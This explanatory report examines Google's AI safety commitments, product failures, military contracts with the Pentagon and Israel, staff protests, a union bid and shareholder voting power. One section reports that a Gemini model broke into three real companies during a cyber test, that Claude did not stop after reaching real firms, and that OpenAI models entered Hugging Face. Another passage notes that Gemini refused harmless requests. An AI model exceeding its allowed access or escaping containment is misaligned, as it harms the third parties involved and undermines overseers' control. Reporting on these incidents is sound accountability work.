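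Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as a breach of promises Google had made at the White House in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google's defence that the release was experimental was weak, because anyone with a Google account could soon use the model and Google was advertising it as its most capable. Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the launch. In the version updated on 9 May, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), it said that the detailed technical report would follow general availability of the 2.5 models.

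On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking promises it had made at the 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. The reply addressed whether the model had been tested, but the lawmakers had also complained that the public could not see the results while people were already using the model.

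Google published a separate framework report on Gemini 3 Pro that November, and Argon's report is far longer than any Google had published before. The criticism may have contributed to these changes, though rivals were also publishing long reports and new laws were starting to require them.

### Failures after Bard

Bard's mistake in its first advertisement was followed by other public failures. Users or journalists found all of them.

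| Date | What went wrong | Cause | Google's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | A video seemed to show Gemini 1.0 talking with someone in real time about what it saw | Google had used still pictures and typed prompts, and shortened the answers | Explained how it had made the video |
| February 2024 | Gemini drew people of colour as German soldiers of the Nazi era | Google had tuned it to show a range of people without excluding cases where that made no sense | Stopped it drawing people, and brought the feature back in August |
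| May 2024 | AI Overviews, the summaries in search, advised putting glue on pizza and eating rocks | The system took jokes and satire on the web literally | Limited the use of satire and forum posts, and showed fewer summaries |
| November 2025 | Gemma invented a sexual misconduct allegation against Marsha Blackburn, a US senator | People were asking factual questions of a small model that Google had meant for developers | Removed it from AI Studio, but not from its interface for developers |
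| January 2026 | The Guardian found misleading medical advice in AI Overviews | Summaries left out context, such as how normal blood test results vary between people | Removed some of the summaries |

The 2023 video was a marketing failure. Gemini could interpret pictures, but the video made it look faster and more fluent than it was. Google was anxious at the time to appear level with OpenAI.

The image failure is more instructive because it came from an attempt to behave responsibly. Image generators often draw doctors as white men unless a developer corrects for it. Google's correction applied too widely, and the model also became so cautious that it refused harmless requests. A few testers asking for historical scenes would have found the problem. Pichai called the results "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch procedures and more testing.

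Three months later AI Overviews failed in a similarly ordinary way. Liz Reid, the head of search, wrote that Google had tested the feature extensively, but that nothing compared with millions of people using it. Her point was fair, since some of the worst examples came from questions that almost nobody had asked before. Google could still have limited the feature to fewer kinds of question at launch, as it did after the complaints.

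None of these cases would have reached a critical level, so the Frontier Safety Framework would not have prevented any of them. Catching them was the job of product reviews, which face more pressure from release dates. AI Overviews belonged to the search division, and the Gemini app did not join Google DeepMind until October 2024. Google has reported progress on the underlying problem. By its own measurements, Argon makes up facts less than a third as often as the model it was compared with, and Carbon makes about half as many unsupported claims as Argon.

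### The intrusions of May 2026

In May 2026 a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a test of its cyber abilities. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI for several laboratories, was running the test with invented companies. The test environment should have had no internet connection, but a mistake left one open.

Irregular told Google about the intrusions at the end of July, after the discovery that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Google did not tell the public, and confirmed the intrusions about seven weeks later, on Friday 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. Google said disclosure was unnecessary because the model had done no damage, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It also said it had made sure that the three companies knew and had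 notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model had mistaken the sites for part of the test, and that "In all three of these instances, the model stopped." If this is accurate, it counts in Google's favour. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) noted that in a similar test, Anthropic's Claude did not stop after realising that it had reached real companies. Irregular said it had fixed the known problems weeks earlier.

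Google's reason for staying silent is less convincing. When a model leaves its test environment, that is important evidence about how well developers can contain such systems, even if the model does no harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed their cases. The public account of Google's case relies on statements from Google and Irregular, which both have reputations to protect.

Google's framework did not require disclosure. It says that Google "aims" to inform governments when a model has reached a critical level and poses a material risk that safeguards have not dealt with. That aim does not cover a model below the critical level, even if the model breaks into a company.

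### Checks from outside

Independent ratings put some pressure on developers by comparing them. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a wider index by the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, rated Google's reporting of tests on biological and chemical weapons as moderately detailed. It rated Anthropic's as highly detailed and found that the Chinese company DeepSeek had published none. Google DeepMind received a C− overall in July 2025, below Anthropic's C+ and OpenAI's C. Raters have to rely heavily on what companies publish, so a company can improve its grade by publishing more without becoming safer.

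On 29 September 2026 Google and five other companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Google may argue that its AGI Futures Council, which includes Alphabet directors, already does part of this. An auditor who could see the launch reviews would be a bigger change. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

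Since January 2026, California has required large developers of frontier AI to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. A delay like the one in publishing Gemini 2.5 Pro's report could now be illegal. Google can still change its framework if it publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 80 seconds of Alphabet's average revenue in 2025.

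The EU's AI Act has much larger penalties. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Google signed the code of practice that explains how to comply, which commits it to sending regulators its framework and a safety report on each such model. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. It can demand information, test a model itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, about $12 billion for Alphabet. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But Google does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so such an order would come after people had started using it, and would apply only in the EU.

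## Can principles, staff or shareholders hold Google to its promises on AI?

The European Commission can order Google to withdraw a model, but the EU's AI Act does not cover military uses. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified work. Staff once pushed Google out of a military contract, but their petitions and resignations did not stop the 2026 agreement. Shareholders have had even less effect, because Alphabet's two founders hold most of the votes.

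### Project Maven and the AI Principles

DeepMind's founders reportedly asked for a ban on military use when they sold their company to Google in 2014. Google made no public promise on the subject until 2018, after its staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google had begun work on Maven in 2017, under a contract reportedly worth about $9 million at first. After staff learned of the contract in early 2018, about 4,000 of them signed a letter asking Pichai to cancel it, and about a dozen resigned.

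On 1 June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. A week later it published its AI Principles, which included four kinds of AI that it would not pursue:

- technology likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, or other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people
- surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms
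- technology whose purpose went against international law and human rights

Google said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required security certifications. The principles may therefore have changed a decision, though Google might have lost the contract anyway.

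The staff revolt kept Google out of Maven but did not stop the programme. Palantir, an American data company, and other contractors took over the work, according to Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* says the system has reportedly helped to choose targets in the Iran war.

### Project Nimbus

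In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. The 2018 list did not clearly forbid this, because a cloud service is a general tool whose main purpose is not to injure anyone, even if one of its customers is an army.

Google has said that Nimbus is not directed at sensitive or classified military work involving weapons or intelligence, Hale reports in *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. Israeli officials have credited Google's cloud with remarkable results in combat in Gaza, according to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*, a Croatian summary of reporting by The Guardian. These statements are hard to reconcile, but both could be true if the army used ordinary cloud services for its own purposes, in which case the exclusion of weapons work would have ruled out much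 less than many staff supposed.

Google treated protesters more harshly than it had in 2018. It fired 28 employees in 2024 after protests against Nimbus, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). That May, nearly 200 DeepMind staff signed a letter asking its leaders to end military customers' access to its technology. They argued that any involvement with armies or weapons makers broke the AI Principles and damaged DeepMind's reputation for responsible AI, as TIME reported. Google kept the Nimbus contract.

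### The exclusions disappear

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a shorter set that had no list of excluded uses.

| Subject | 2018 | From February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not pursue them | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance | Google will not pursue it where it violates international norms | Not mentioned |
| International law and human rights | Google will not pursue technology whose purpose goes against them | Google will use human oversight, due diligence and feedback to stay in line with them |
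| Risk of harm | Google will go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Google will develop AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks |

The last row hardly changed. The important difference is that outsiders could roughly check the old exclusions by asking whether a project was a weapon, but only Google can say how it now weighs benefits against risks. It can also count national security as a benefit.

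Hassabis and James Manyika explained the change in a blog post, writing that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments to support national security. This is a serious argument, because China's military also uses AI, and a government that cannot buy the best models from careful companies may buy worse ones from careless companies. But it is an argument for working with armed forces under some limits, and Google could have made it while keeping a ban on, for example, weapons that choose their own targets.

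In 2018, Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind signed a separate public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. They have not withdrawn it.

### The Pentagon agreement

Google signed the agreement on classified work in the last week of April 2026. The technology news site The Information obtained the terms, which allow the Pentagon to use Google's models for "any lawful governmental purpose". Another clause covers the two uses critics fear most, mass surveillance inside the United States and autonomous weapons. In the wording Transformer published, the AI "should not be used for" either without "appropriate" human oversight.

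Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, an American research group, pointed out that "should not" creates no duty that a court could enforce, unlike "shall not". Google also accepted that it has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Common Dreams reported that the company must adjust its safety settings at the government's request, which Bullock read as an obligation to remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful use.

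"Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who say that American agencies may buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI. This can amount to mass surveillance of Americans without breaking the law.

Many of Gemini's safeguards depend on monitoring how people use it, which Google cannot easily do on classified networks because they have no connection to the public internet. Andreas Kirsch, a Google DeepMind scientist who later resigned, told the BBC that the company seemed to have limited visibility into the military's use of its models, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. According to the same article, nobody had shown that Google's models were choosing targets independently. One Google DeepMind researcher told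 Fortune that models such as Gemini were still too slow and too large to run on a drone, and was more worried about the precedent for stronger systems.

Human oversight can also fail when a person is in charge. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that nobody can properly check hundreds of targets that an AI system has picked in a short time. The agreement does not define "appropriate" oversight for that case.

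Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote in an internal newsletter that Google supported the consensus in the field on lawful use. Google's strongest argument is that an elected government, bound by courts and legislators, arguably has a better claim than a company to decide how its army uses a technology. But the law has not caught up with what AI can do, so deferring to it leaves some of the uses that worry people most without any limit.

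Google could also point to its competitors. The Pentagon reached agreements with seven AI companies, including Google, according to Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026).

| Company | Response to the Pentagon's terms by May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused; the Pentagon called it a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using its products |
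| OpenAI | Accepted; after protests Sam Altman called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it |
| xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon | Accepted similar terms |
| Google | Accepted, with weaker limits than OpenAI's on the available evidence |

Bullock and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, made the last comparison. It is uncertain because less of OpenAI's contract is public, and other clauses might weaken its guarantees.

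Anthropic went to court over its designation. Its refusal did not ruin the company, which listed successfully on the stock market in November. The same treatment might have cost Google more, because Google Cloud sells a much wider range of services to companies that also work for the Pentagon. A threat to that business probably mattered more to Google than the direct value of the military work. The Pentagon's 2025 AI award to Google was worth up to $200 million, about four hours of Alphabet's revenue that year.

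### Petitions and resignations in 2026

Staff had tried for months to prevent the agreement. Alex Turner, the alignment researcher who resigned in June, described the campaign on his blog, turntrout. More than 250 Google DeepMind employees signed his petition asking Dean to oppose the deal. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, and he had criticised mass surveillance in public. Turner wrote 25 pages of alternative contract terms, which included a review body that Dean might lead. Hassabis told him to send them to two senior policy staff, who Turner says did not act on the proposal before Google signed.

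This account gives only one side, and Google's managers may have judged that the Pentagon would never accept such terms. But Transformer also reported that senior managers had repeatedly assured staff that Google would not give in. Employees learned of the signing from the press.

More than 600 employees wrote to Pichai that week. The number of signatures later reached about 1,000, according to a researcher who spoke to Fortune. This was a much smaller protest than in 2018, relative to the size of the company:

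- 2018: 4,000 ÷ 85,000 employees = 4.7%
- 2026: 1,000 ÷ 190,000 employees = 0.5%

Turner's 250 signatures came from about 4% of Google DeepMind's staff, close to the company-wide share in 2018. Opposition was therefore strong among the people who build the models but had not spread far beyond them. Some staff did not know about the letter or the agreement.

Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google had learned from the episode. It closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Layoffs across the industry had also made people more afraid for their jobs. Three other changes probably mattered at least as much. Rivals had accepted the same terms, so a researcher who left in protest had fewer places to go. The Pentagon had shown that it would punish a refusal, and Google no longer had a written promise that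 its staff could accuse it of breaking.

Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned in October. Liguori had worked on making electricity grids run efficiently. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, from HR NEWS, reports that she used sick leave and holiday to stop work for a time after the April deal, and concluded that staff should have gone on strike. A Google spokesperson told the BBC that the company reviews all its public-sector contracts against its policies and AI principles and protects staff who raise concerns, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. A researcher of Palestinian origin disputes the last point, claiming in a legal case that Google unfairly dismissed them for protesting. Google contests the claim.

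The resignations led Google to change its employment contracts but not its agreement with the Pentagon. After Liguori and Kirsch drew attention to the lifetime ban on criticising Google, the company dropped it for new employees. By December it was considering changing existing contracts too, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026).

### The union bid

In May 2026 staff in London began what Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, described as an attempt to form the first union at a frontier AI laboratory. Members of the Communication Workers Union at the laboratory voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition. Only existing union members took part, though several headlines reported a vote by the whole staff. Google was right to reply, as quoted in Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*,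 that there had been no vote to unionise.

The campaigners want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the 2018 exclusions, set up an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse work on moral grounds. The proposed ethics body resembles what DeepMind's founders thought they had won in 2014.

1. The Communication Workers Union and another union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them for at least 1,000 staff and gave it ten working days to answer.
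2. Google declined but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, as LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reported. It told staff that the talks could lead to a formal ballot within months.
3. On 1 December, Steinhorn wrote that about 1,200 staff would vote soon. No date or result was public.
4. If more people vote yes than no, the unions will bargain for everyone in the group, including people who did not join.

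Even if they win, the law gives them the right to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Google's position is that bargaining is limited to those subjects. An employer can agree to discuss more, but the union cannot force it to. British law also protects strikers only when a dispute is mainly about employment matters, such as pay or the allocation of work. A strike to cancel the Pentagon agreement would probably fall outside that protection, while a strike for an individual right to refuse military work might fall within it. The fourth demand is therefore the most practical, although it would let objectors refuse the work without changing what Google sells.

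The unions could still gain informal power. Campaigners have discussed "research strikes", in which staff would stop doing work that significantly improves Gemini. Google cannot quickly replace such people, but it could move work to California, where many of Gemini's developers already are. Steinhorn's optimism about the staff's leverage also deserves some caution, because a firm that campaigns for workers publishes the newsletter. A separate union, Prospect, won access to Google's British staff in November under new rules, according to Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules*.

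### Who holds the votes

Employees receive part of their pay in Alphabet's Class C shares, which carry no votes. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) gives the figures for each class as of 6 April 2026, and the analysis *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) calculates each class's percentage of the total.

| Class | Shares (million) | Votes per share | Votes (million) | Share of all votes |
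|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,824 | 1 | 5,824 | 41.1% |
| B | 836 | 10 | 8,358 | 58.9% |
| C | 5,456 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Page has 27.4% of Alphabet's votes and Brin has 25.3%. Together they hold 52.7% of the votes with only about 6% of the shares, so they win any vote on which they agree. If every Class A shareholder opposed them, the opposition would reach 41.1%.

On 5 June 2026, for example, shareholders cast 12.37 billion votes on a proposal to give each share one vote. Alphabet does not publish results by class, so the calculation assumes that all Class B shareholders voted against the proposal, as the board advised.

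- votes for: 3,847 million
- Class B votes against: 836 million × 10 ≈ 8,358 million
- official support: 3,847 ÷ 12,370 = 31.1%
- support without Class B: 3,847 ÷ (12,370 − 8,358) = 95.9%

The proposal lost by more than two to one, although nearly all the outside votes supported it. The founders hold 52.7% of the voting power, but they cast about 60% of the votes because many other shareholders do not vote. The result hardly changes from year to year. The proposal got 30.7% in 2023, based on the counts in Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023), and 30.6% in 2025, when its sponsor estimated outside support at 98%, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*.

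### The proposals on AI

Shareholders rejected proposals on board oversight of AI and on AI-generated misinformation in 2024. More proposals followed in 2025 and 2026. Most of these proposals are requests for a report, and they are not binding even if they pass. The 2025 counts come from TechGraph, and the 2025 percentages exclude abstentions.

| Year | Subject | For (million) | Against (million) | Support | Estimate without Class B |
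|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Human rights checks in conflict zones | 562 | 11,900 | 4.5% | No estimate |
| 2025 | AI-driven advertising and human rights | 1,780 | 10,690 | 14.3% | No estimate |
| 2026 | Oversight of the data used to train AI | 1,511 | 10,807 | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| 2026 | Misinformation made with AI | 1,146 | 11,180 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| 2026 | Board oversight of AI | 461 | 11,863 | 3.7% | 11.5% |
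| 2026 | Water use and AI | 185 | 12,131 | 1.5% | 4.6% |

The last column shows that none of the 2026 proposals on AI would have passed under one share, one vote, so the founders' extra votes did not decide the results. Outside investors overwhelmingly want equal votes, but most do not want to use them to restrict Google's AI. Some may have found the proposals badly drafted or unnecessary. The board had told them that Google's AI Principles already reduced the risk of misinformation, though it did not promise to keep those principles unchanged.

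The 2025 proposal on conflict zones came closest to addressing military use. No 2026 proposal mentioned military use by name, and none could have addressed the Pentagon agreement, because Alphabet sent out the ballot on 24 April, just before Google signed. Shareholders could first vote on the agreement at the 2027 annual meeting.

The proposal on board oversight asked Alphabet to add AI to the duties of its Audit Committee. The board replied that it already had enough technical expertise and had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. That committee covers legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, which would include most problems with AI, and its three members are independent directors. But Alphabet's summary of the committees' duties does not mention AI, and the new committee met only once in 2025. The full board, which includes Page, Brin and Pichai, still decides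 strategy, including whether to sell AI to armies.

A lawsuit is more likely than the proposal to have prompted Alphabet to act before the vote, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that the proposal did. In 2025 Alphabet settled a shareholder case over its antitrust violations by promising to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to create a separate board committee on risk.

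### What has changed a decision

| Means | Decision it changed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Published principles | Perhaps the withdrawal from the Pentagon cloud contest in 2018 | Google also lacked certifications |
| Staff petitions | The end of Maven in 2018 and of the outside advisory council in 2019 | Many signatures, wide publicity and little money at stake |
| Resignations | The lifetime ban on criticism, in 2026 | Press coverage, and a clause of little value to Google |
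| Union | None so far | The ballot had not taken place |
| Shareholder votes | None | The founders can outvote everyone else |
| Shareholder lawsuit | The new board committee, in 2025 | A court could have imposed a cost |

Google gave way to protesters when it had little to lose. By leaving Maven it lost a small contract and some goodwill in Washington, while keeping the contract might have driven away many engineers. In 2026 the Pentagon had made refusal damaging to Google, and the protest was too small to make acceptance damaging too. The principles helped mainly because protesters could quote them, which is a good reason for the union to want the 2018 list back even though Google could delete it again.

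Page and Brin could also use their votes to have the exclusions restored, even if every other investor objected, and no fund manager could remove them for it. Neither has publicly asked for this, and Brin has spent the past two years urging the laboratory to move faster.

Timing also helped the protesters in 2018. Google let the Maven contract expire, which was much easier than breaking an agreement with the Pentagon. Staff had learned of the contract about a year before it ended, early enough to campaign against renewal. Opponents of the 2026 agreement will need a similar opportunity, but Google has not said when that agreement comes up for renewal.
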